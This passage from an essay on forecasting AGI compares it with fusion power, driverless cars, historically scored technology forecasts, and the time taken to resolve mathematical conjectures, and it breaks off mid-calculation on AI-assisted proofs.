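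Private companies promise to be much quicker. The largest, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is assembling a compact tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports total funding of $4 billion and an expected gain above 10. SPARC's start has slipped from 2025 to 2027, but the company's target for supplying the grid has barely moved. Fabius Maximus' *The bright light of fusion might burn away climate doomsters’ fears* (2018) quotes its chief executive, Robert Mumgaard, speaking in March 2018 of putting fusion on the grid in 15 years, which meant 2033. The company still says the early 2030s. It is unusual for a fusion target to hold for eight years, although the hardest tests are still ahead.

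Most of the other companies are further from a power plant than their announcements suggest. In October 2026 General Fusion celebrated heating its fuel past 1 keV (MindLounge, *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant*, 2026), about a twentieth of the temperature assumed above for a tokamak. *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company* (Proctor, 2026) reports a shot that produced 1.27 × 10^12 neutrons. That many reactions release less than four joules, and NIF's best shot released more than two million times as much. *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), published on Commonwealth's own blog, acknowledges that only one machine has achieved net fusion energy, meaning a scientific gain above 1.

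### How far the comparison with AGI holds

Money is the clearest difference between fusion and AI. For decades, American fusion research received less than its planners had said they needed. Private investment has grown quickly since then, reaching a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to nuclear-news. But Commonwealth says its $4 billion is about 30% of everything the industry has raised, which would put the total at only about $13 billion. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. Dina (2026) explains in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn* that some of fusion's new money depends on AI, because investors expect data centres to need the electricity.

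AI researchers therefore have much less reason than fusion researchers to say that nobody paid for their plan. Their funding makes early success more likely, but if AI companies still miss their dates, that will be better evidence of difficulty than fusion's missed dates were.

Experiments in AI can also be far cheaper. Pacific Fusion is building a test facility in New Mexico that will cost about $1 billion, and aims to achieve net energy gain there by 2030, according to Heatmap's *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026). The prize-winning neural network of 2012 needed only two graphics cards. The largest models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, but researchers can try an idea on a small model first, and the result often carries over. Fusion researchers can do this less, because a small tokamak loses heat too quickly to show how a burning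 plasma behaves. A year of AI research therefore contains many more attempts than a year of fusion research. Ways to count these attempts are discussed in later sections.

This advantage might not last. The triple product rose quickly while each new machine was affordable, and stopped rising when the next one was too expensive. If further progress towards AGI required ever larger training runs, AI could stall in the same way once investors refused to pay for the next one.

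Partial success is worth more in AI than in fusion. A tokamak with a gain of 0.6 has no electricity to sell, and NIF owes much of its funding to research on nuclear weapons. An AI model that can do a third of someone's job can immediately earn money to help pay for the next model. Fusion has had to rely on governments and investors who were willing to wait, and the 1976 plan shows what happened when they weren't. Revenue does not guarantee that AI companies will reach AGI, since it may draw them towards products that don't require it.

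Fusion power and AGI both have a working example in nature, but the brain is a more useful example than the sun. The sun shows that fusion releases energy, but it relies on the gravity of its enormous mass, and its core produces less heat per cubic metre than a human body does. A reactor has to work in a completely different way. The brain is already a practical size and runs on about 20 watts. It shows that general intelligence doesn't require a huge machine or a lot of power, although it doesn't show how to build one from silicon.

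These differences make fusion a poor guide to how long AGI will take. Its history is more useful as a reason to distrust forecasts that name a year, particularly those that depend on money nobody has promised or extend a trend to machines people can't afford.

AGI is harder to forecast than fusion in one respect. Physicists agree on what a reactor must do and can measure how close they are, while AI researchers disagree about what would count as success and have no equivalent of the triple product. AGI must also cost no more than a human worker, so it corresponds to commercial fusion power rather than scientific gain. A machine that matched people at every task for a hundred times the price would be a historic result, but like NIF's December 2022 shot, it would leave the economic problem unsolved.

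## Driverless cars as a promise kept late and in part

Car and technology companies missed almost every date they set for driverless cars in the 2010s, and several gave up. But by late 2026, one company was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week. Unlike fusion power stations, driverless cars have partly arrived, so we can compare how their record looked before and after.

### From the desert to the taxi

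DARPA, the US military's research agency, started the modern effort with a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004. Fifteen vehicles set out on a course of about 140 miles, and the best covered just over seven. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to drive about 60 miles among other moving vehicles and obey traffic rules. Six of the eleven finalists finished.

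Google hired leading members of the winning teams and in 2009 began the project that became Waymo. Other companies followed, and their executives started giving dates for when driverless cars would arrive.

| Year | Who | What they promised | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people could experience self-driving cars | 2017 |
| 2013 | Nissan | Several commercially viable models with autonomous driving | 2020 |
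| 2016 | Ford | A mass-produced car with no steering wheel or pedals, in commercial taxi service | 2021 |
| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides | 2021 |
| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at large scale in dense cities | 2019 |
| 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 |
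| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |

Nobody kept any of these promises on time. Brin's, the most modest, came true about three years late, in October 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix.

Meanwhile, other programmes closed. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was not watching the road, and Uber sold its driverless unit in December 2020. Argo, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, shut down in October 2022. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise got further. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that it was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. But one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems.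 General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and disbanded it in December 2024.

### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo is still far short of its 2018 plan, in which it hoped for a million rides a day and planned a fleet of 20,000 cars. It provides half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day, which is 7% of the number it hoped for. Its fleet of 4,488 cars is less than a quarter of the planned size.

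Waymo's safety record is good. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) gives the difference as 841 injury-causing crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

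Waymo chose the comparison itself, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

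Waymo has done much worse on freeways. It began taking passengers onto California's freeways in November 2025. In the spring of 2026 it stopped freeway rides nationwide and recalled nearly 4,000 cars after more than a dozen incidents in which its cars entered closed construction zones (Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into another construction closure, and soon afterwards one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again paused freeway rides everywhere.

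Waymo has since issued two recalls of its whole fleet, as *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports. One covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November Waymo's only remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. None of the freeway incidents caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem.

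### Why the demonstrations misled people

The cars in the 2007 contest could follow a road, obey signs and avoid each other, which is most of what a driver does most of the time. The remaining difficulty was handling unusual situations. A short demonstration contains very few of them, so it was natural to think after the contest that most of the work was done.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and each turns up once in a million miles on average. A car will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles. A car that can handle none of them still has a 94% chance of getting through a 60-mile demonstration without meeting any. Now suppose engineers test the car for 1.3 million miles, about as far as Google's cars had driven themselves by 2015, and permanently fix every problem they meet. They will still have missed about 27% of the kinds, and a car will meet one of those about every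 3,700 miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles in a year would meet three or four of them.

The real problem is harder, because some situations are much rarer than this and fixes don't always work. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into construction zones again in the autumn, months after the company learned of the problem.

Some situations also become difficult only when many cars meet them at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. The staff could not answer quickly enough, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

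Even a car that could handle every situation its engineers had thought of would need an enormous amount of driving to prove that it was safe. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless car has a probability *F* of a fatal accident in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, we need a distance so long that a car exactly as dangerous as a human would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

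*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To reliably detect that a car was 20% safer than human drivers, testers would need about 11 billion miles, or five centuries with the same fleet. Less serious accidents are more common and therefore easier to study. For injuries, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 3.9 million.

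Google's 1.3 million miles without a death in 2015 were almost useless as evidence about fatal accidents. Ordinary human drivers would have covered that distance without a death about 99% of the time, and drivers ten times as dangerous would have done so 87% of the time.

Waymo has now driven enough miles to show that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers, but it has only just reached the minimum needed for any firm conclusion about deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures are also hard to interpret because the cars and their software keep changing. Miles driven in 2023 therefore only partly reflect how the current system performs.

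### When a programme counts as fulfilled

Whether driverless cars have arrived depends on the definition, since Waymo's service meets some possible definitions but not others. Brooks recalls that the term originally included a family car that could take its owner anywhere with nobody driving. People now mostly use it for taxis.

| What counts as success | End of 2020 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
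| The public can ride somewhere without a driver | Yes | Yes |
| The service covers at least ten US cities | No | Yes |
| The service includes freeways | No | No, after limited use in 2025 and 2026 |
| The cars need no remote human help | No | No |
| The cars can use all roads in any weather | No | No |

According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas even before the November pause.

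The row about human help is the most contentious. Remote staff respond to queries from the cars, and Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Reimer says the result "is not autonomous driving." That standard seems too strict from a passenger's point of view, since nobody is at the wheel either way. The distinction matters more for the economics, because a taxi that often needs rescuing may cost more than one with a driver. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business is profitable.

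The definition of AGI requires software to do "virtually any cognitive task", which is closer to driving on all roads in any weather than to driving in some cities. We should therefore expect software to do a great deal of valuable work for years before it qualifies as AGI. And if AGI must cost no more than a human, the cost has to include the people who check its work and step in when it gets stuck.

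### The same record in 2020 and 2026

Whether a programme has succeeded depends as much on when we score it as on how we define success. The table lists five well-known American programmes, and a programme counts as successful once it has given driverless rides to the general public.

| Programme | Began | First public driverless rides | Closed or sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, later Waymo | 2009 | 2020 | Still running |
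| Cruise | 2013 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Zoox (owned by Amazon) | 2014 | 2025 | Still running |
| Uber | 2015 | Never | 2020 |
| Argo | 2016 | Never | 2022 |

At the start of 2020, none of the five programmes had succeeded. By 2026 three had, or two if success also requires the programme to survive. None had met the strictest definition, which is driving on all roads in any weather. These programmes are famous and were well funded, so their success rate doesn't fairly represent everyone who has tried to build a driverless car.

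The success rate of zero in 2020 was misleading because it counted unfinished programmes as failures. A better method is to count the years each programme spent trying. By the start of 2020, the five programmes had together spent 33 years without a success. If we count each programme's years only until it first succeeds or closes, the total by 2026 is 42 years with three successes, or about 7% a year. At a constant 7% chance per year, 33 years without a success would happen about 9% of the time. So either the early record was somewhat unlucky or, more plausibly, the chance of success rose as the technology improved. A forecaster in 2020 who assumed the next few years would be like the previous ten would have missed such a rise.

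### Two arguments from one case

Pessimists about AGI use driverless cars as a warning that the last stretch of a hard problem can be slow. The first public service came thirteen years after the 2007 contest, and nineteen years after the contest the cars still can't be trusted near roadworks on a freeway. Current AI systems show a similar gap between impressive results and dependable work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on research mathematics than on tests of practical work. Pessimists conclude that anyone who extrapolates from the best demonstrations will predict a date for AGI that is much too early.

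Optimists cite the same history as a case of delay mistaken for failure. California had stopped only Cruise's robotaxis, and Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco, when the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics might feel "ultimately validated" now that the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The closures of Uber's, Argo's and Cruise's programmes also made the goal look more distant than it was, because only one company had to succeed. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of success, four will fail on average, but there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds. Companies that share methods do not succeed or fail independently, so the true figure would be lower for both driverless cars and AGI.

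Both arguments are sound, but they answer different questions. The first is about how long it takes to get from a good demonstration to a system that works almost everywhere, and the second is about whether missed dates and closed programmes mean the goal is out of reach. Someone could consistently accept both and expect AGI to arrive later than its builders say, after partial versions have changed many jobs.

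The warning about the last stretch probably applies to some kinds of AGI work more than others. Engineers had to find many of the rare situations on real roads, where a mistake can kill someone. A company can test a program that writes software on millions of tasks in a day and check many of the answers automatically, so progress from a demonstration to reliable work should be quicker for software than it was for cars. Progress may be just as slow in jobs where serious mistakes are rare and hard to reproduce in a test, such as running a hospital ward or a power grid.

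## Technology forecasts written down in advance and later scored

People who cite fusion or driverless cars as precedents for AGI already know how those programmes have gone so far. An old list of forecasts avoids this problem, because its authors chose the items before anyone knew the outcomes. Several researchers have counted how many of the forecasts on such lists came true.

### What a fixed list keeps and what it leaves out

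Statisticians call a sample prospective if someone chose it before learning the outcomes, and retrospective if someone chose it afterwards. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of a hundred innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included the pervasive use of computers in business, now commonplace, and human hibernation lasting months. Hardly anyone remembers expecting hibernation, so a retrospective collection of anecdotes would probably have omitted that forecast, but because it is on the printed list, it counts as a failure.

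Some selection remains, because forecasters decided what to include. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an expert survey for the RAND Corporation that began by asking for inventions that were "urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years". The weapons panel suggested 58 developments, and the organisers dropped 26 because most of the panel thought they were infeasible, ineffective or both. Goals that experts considered hopeless are therefore missing, so the success rate should be higher than it would be for all the goals people have had. Scorers also select when they choose well-known lists and skip forecasts too vague to check.

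### The RAND survey of 1964

The RAND survey used the Delphi method, which was developed at RAND. Experts answer questions anonymously in writing, see a summary of the group's answers and the reasons for extreme ones, and may then revise their own. This is meant to stop the loudest or most eminent person from swaying everyone else. The survey had 82 participants, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, in six panels that covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires. For most technologies, the experts gave the year by which they thought the chance of success would reach 50%, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median.

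The table shows some of the results. Dates marked "by" come from Gordon and Helmer's sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000, which they based on the panels' answers.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 | On time |
| New ultra-light synthetic materials | 1971 | On time |
| Automatic translating machines | By 1984 | About twenty years late |
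| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | At least thirty years late |
| Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | Not yet |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | Not yet |
| Affordable control of regional weather | 1990 | Not yet |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not yet |
| People on Mars | By 2000 | Not yet |

The space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the space programme's firm timetable, but Congress began cutting NASA's budget before the first Moon landing. The panel's dates, like those in the American fusion plan of 1976, depended on funding that never came.

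In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) checked 61 forecasts from the survey and counted 11 successes. That is 18%, although the study gives the figure as 16%. Across all 16 documents Mullins examined, 152 of 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

Mullins's test was strict about timing. If a forecast gave a single date, the event had to happen within 30% of the predicted wait. An innovation that the panel expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, therefore had to arrive between 1989 and 2011. The experts had never claimed to be that precise. On average, the middle half of their answers ran from two-thirds of the median wait to five-thirds of it, which for a median of 2000 means 1988 to 2024. Suppose that the real dates had followed the same distribution, and that each quarter of it was evenly spread. The share of events inside Mullins's window would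 have been

0.25 × (0.30 / 0.33) + 0.25 × (0.30 / 0.67) ≈ 34%.

A perfectly calibrated panel would be expected to score only 34% on this test. The RAND experts' 18% is poor even against that benchmark, though not as poor as it looks against 100%.

Mullins also seems to have taken some dates from the sketches of 1984 and 2000 instead of the panels' medians. The science panel expected general immunisation in 1994, for example, but Mullins dates the forecast to 2000. This made no difference to the score for immunisation, which has not arrived, but an innovation that appeared in 1970, as a panel expected, could count as a failure if the forecast was dated to 1984.

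Gordon (2016), who co-authored the survey, scored it more generously in *The Delphi Method*, naming 13 forecasts that were on target and five big misses. He calls his review cursory, ignores the predicted dates, and chose which forecasts to mention. He also made at least one forecast easier to fulfil. The panel had predicted "reliable weather forecasts", with a median date of 1975, and Gordon credits it with predicting "more reliable" ones.

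When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the spread of the experts' answers typically shrank by three-eighths. This agreement is not evidence that the experts were right, because people can converge on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), also published by RAND, Sackman called the Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

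In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed Kahn and Wiener's list more carefully, asking eight people with experience in a range of scientific fields to rate each of the hundred forecasts on a five-point scale. The top two grades were for innovations that had materialised, and the other three were "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computing, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to hibernation, missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining.

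Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) rejects a milder reading, in which they thought only that each of those forecasts had a good chance, because they followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so they must have given each of the first hundred a higher probability than that. On this reading, two of the most respected forecasters of their day judged these innovations very likely, and slightly fewer than half of them occurred in time.

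Mullins checked a different selection of forecasts from the same book and found that 12 of 32 (37.5%) had succeeded. The two results are fairly close considering how differently the scorers worked.

### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of the three writers' non-fiction and graded each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead.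 The table adds totals and counts predictions rated 4 or 5 as difficult.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Success rate, ambiguous left out | Success rate, difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |
| All three | 171 | 218 | 69 | 44% | 40% (25 of 62) |

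In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983.

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He reads Albright's result the same way. In his view, past forecasters were often far too confident but could still make interesting predictions with a 40 to 50% chance of coming true. He expects recent forecasts of advanced AI to be at least as good, because people have worked much harder on them.

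Several problems make this record less impressive. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scorers also had to judge decades later how difficult each prediction had been, and it is hard to do this without being influenced by what happened. Some of the grades were doubtful. For example, Arb at first marked Heinlein correct for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, then downgraded this to ambiguous after a reader objected. Finally, science-fiction writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may be less likely to remain famous. If so, Karnofsky's choice of writers still partly favoured those whose predictions held up better.

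The software engineer Dan Luu scored predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and got far worse results. Among predictions clear enough to grade, Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, but Luu got 7% from the same list of predictions that one of them had cited. Karnofsky mentions a third assessment, which covers the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one.

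Luu found that people with deep knowledge of their subject had better records, but he picked these people from memory and admits that this could bias the comparison. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader collection of American predictions with their outcomes and found that specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. Wise's study is the better evidence on this point, and it agrees with Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about AI predictions.

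### Computing against everything else

Albright divided Kahn and Wiener's forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with about 45% of the whole list, so the average for the other eight fields must have been below 45%.

The economist John Kay suggests why. Someone in 1966 who assumed that materials, transport and drugs would keep changing at their recent pace would have expected far more progress than occurred, and would have underestimated progress only in electronics. The forecasters assumed rapid progress almost everywhere, but it continued only in electronics.

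The RAND survey has a similar pattern. In medicine, contraceptive pills, organ transplants and artificial organs all arrived, but general immunisation did not. The most ambitious forecasts in energy and space did worse. The Moon base forecast failed for a different reason from the fusion power forecast, because engineers could probably have built a base if governments had kept paying.

The gap between 45% and 80% is a fivefold difference in odds, which would raise a 20% chance of AGI by some date to 55%. This adjustment is justified only if AGI resembles the computing forecasts that succeeded. The ones that Albright's judges rated highest required cheaper and more widespread versions of machines that already worked in 1967, but no AGI existed then, not even a small or expensive one.

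The RAND forecasts that required a machine to understand something are closer to AGI, and they did worse. The experts expected automatic translation by 1984 and high-IQ machines by 2000, and both took decades longer. But both did arrive, unlike fusion power and the Moon base. This suggests that computing goals may be more likely than others to be reached eventually, though not necessarily on time. Two examples picked with hindsight are weak evidence, so an adjustment of much less than fivefold seems safer.

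### Late, over budget or never finished

Mullins found that long-term forecasts were about as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early. But the average error leaves out overdue events such as fusion power and the Mars landing, because nobody can calculate how late an event is until it happens.

Data on large projects have the opposite problem, because people often mistake lateness for failure. Bent Flyvbjerg has collected figures on more than 16,000 such projects, from railways and dams to computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

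A bridge that opens two years late still carries traffic, so 99.5% is not the failure rate for large projects. These data also cannot show how often projects fail completely, because researchers need a final cost to calculate an overrun, and a project abandoned halfway may never have one.

The size of the overruns is more informative. On average, nuclear power stations cost 120% more than planned and solar farms only 1% more. Computing projects overran by 73% on average, but a few disasters account for all of this. The worst 18% overran by an average of 447%, so the others must have come in about 9% under budget:

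(73 − 0.18 × 447) / 0.82 ≈ −9.

Most of the projects Flyvbjerg studied involve building something engineers already know how to build. His data are therefore a guide to delays and costs for the parts of AI development that are ordinary construction, such as data centres and power stations, but they do not show how likely researchers are to discover how to build AGI. If a company announced that it knew how to build AGI and needed only four more years, Flyvbjerg's figures would be a good reason to expect it to take longer.

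### From hit rates to a base rate for AGI

On these lists, the success rate for forecasts of ambitious technology ranges from about a fifth to a half. The RAND survey is at the bottom of this range, at 18%. The rate was 37% for Mullins's technology forecasts from all documents, 44% for the three writers, and about 45% for Kahn and Wiener's hundred forecasts. Wise found that less than half of the American predictions made between 1890 and 1940 had come true or were coming true. Luu's scores are well below this range, and Albright's figure for computing is well above it.

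The success rate depends surprisingly little on how far ahead people look. In Mullins's data it was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* page, which is self-graded, covers forecasts of about a year and lists 33 hits among 69 predictions, or 48%.

If forecasters made the same predictions at every horizon, more of those predictions would come true over forty years than over one. Forecasters probably make more ambitious predictions when they have a longer horizon, and leave out whatever seems certain or hopeless. If so, a hit rate depends as much on which predictions people find worth making as on how difficult technology is. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mainly because Caplan's predictions were very conservative. A base rate of a fifth to a half therefore applies to a forecast of AGI by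 a given date only if that forecast is about as bold as a typical prediction on these lists.

AGI is more ambitious than most of the technologies in these forecasts. Gordon and Helmer listed the science panel's 31 breakthroughs in order of expected date, and all 13 that Gordon later claimed as successes were among the first 19. The last 12 included drugs that raise intelligence, chemical control of ageing, and control of gravity. None of them has clearly happened, although some are not due yet. A forecaster who thinks AGI is comparable to these 12 should start with a probability well below a fifth.

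The answers to the RAND item closest to AGI also depended heavily on its wording. When the organisers first asked the automation panel about machine intelligence, in vaguer terms, at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and explained that it only had to answer printed questions. The final median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 1984 to 2000. The new question was much easier to score, but a machine could pass the test and still be unable to do most people's jobs.

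## Open problems in mathematics and a base rate that broke in 2026

People who score technology forecasts often disagree about whether a prediction came true. Mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved, are much easier to score. Most have a known starting date, and mathematicians usually agree on when one is proved or disproved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists examples including the Adams conjecture, which took 8 years to prove, the Weil conjectures (24 years), the Burnside conjecture (60) and the Heawood conjecture (78). Conjectures therefore gave the cleanest base rate for hard intellectual goals until 2026, when the rate of solutions rose about a hundredfold.

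### Allowing for problems that are still open

Those four conjectures took 42.5 years on average to settle, but this is a poor estimate of how long conjectures last because it leaves out those that are still open. Including the current ages of the open ones would still underestimate it, since they will last longer than they have so far.

Statisticians handle this with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which is common in medical studies where some patients are still alive at the end. For each age at which a conjecture was settled, the method calculates what share of the conjectures that had reached that age stayed open, then multiplies these shares together. An open conjecture counts until its present age and then drops out. The table includes the four real conjectures and two imaginary ones, one still open after 40 years and the other after 100.

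| Age when one was proved | Open just before | Share that stayed open | Estimated share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 24 years | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 60 years | 3 | 2/3 | 44% |
| 78 years | 2 | 1/2 | 22% |

Someone who looked only at the four proved conjectures would conclude that none lasts more than 78 years.

Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how AI Impacts applied this method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the group collected in 2014 and updated in 2020. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. On that curve, half of all conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. A conjecture's age makes no difference to its prospects, and the annual chance of a solution is always

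1 − 2^(−1/117) ≈ 0.0059, or about 1 in 170.

Davidson later used this figure in his forecast of AGI. Bergal claims only that the figure may be informative to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics.

Bergal also warns that these are the conjectures people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, or any conjecture that was solved very recently, which would make the rate look too high. But especially hard conjectures may also be more famous, which would make it look too low. Few conjectures are old enough to show the far end of the curve.

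*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012), an earlier study of similar data, estimated a somewhat faster rate of 1 in 100 a year. It used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which 60 had been settled. Hisano and Sornette suspected that many conjectures solved within a few decades were missing, because a conjecture usually becomes famous by resisting proof or by being unusually important. They left out durations under 20 years to try to reduce this problem.

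Hisano and Sornette were responding to a *New Scientist* article about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. From 18 solved problems, the article had estimated a roughly 50% chance of an answer by 2024. Hisano and Sornette's own estimate was 41%, which seems too high given their rate of 1 in 100 a year. It matches 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53), the chance of solving a problem within 53 years of 1971, when P versus NP was posed. But about 40 of those years had already passed without a solution, so the chance for the remaining years was only about 12%. The problem is still open.

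In 2011, a critic of the article had raised the more basic objection that such calculations assume the process of solving problems stays the same, even though the number of mathematicians has grown and their tools have improved. Hisano and Sornette agreed, and found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year. They concluded that they could not make a meaningful forecast because mathematics was changing too much and they had too little data.

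### Thirty-two of a hundred

In 2023 the leading AI models still struggled with arithmetic, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. By 2025 they had almost caught up with the best high-school competitors. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems.

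Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dated from 1859. Armstrong and Sotala had compared predicting AI to guessing when someone would prove it. On Bergal's curve, about 37% of conjectures stay open for at least 167 years, so the hypothesis had not been open unusually long. One proof, however famous, is also weak evidence that the rate at which conjectures are resolved has changed.

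A list of problems gives a better test. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved in the six months to early December 2026. At 1 in 170 a year, the expected number was

100 × 0.5 / 170 ≈ 0.3.

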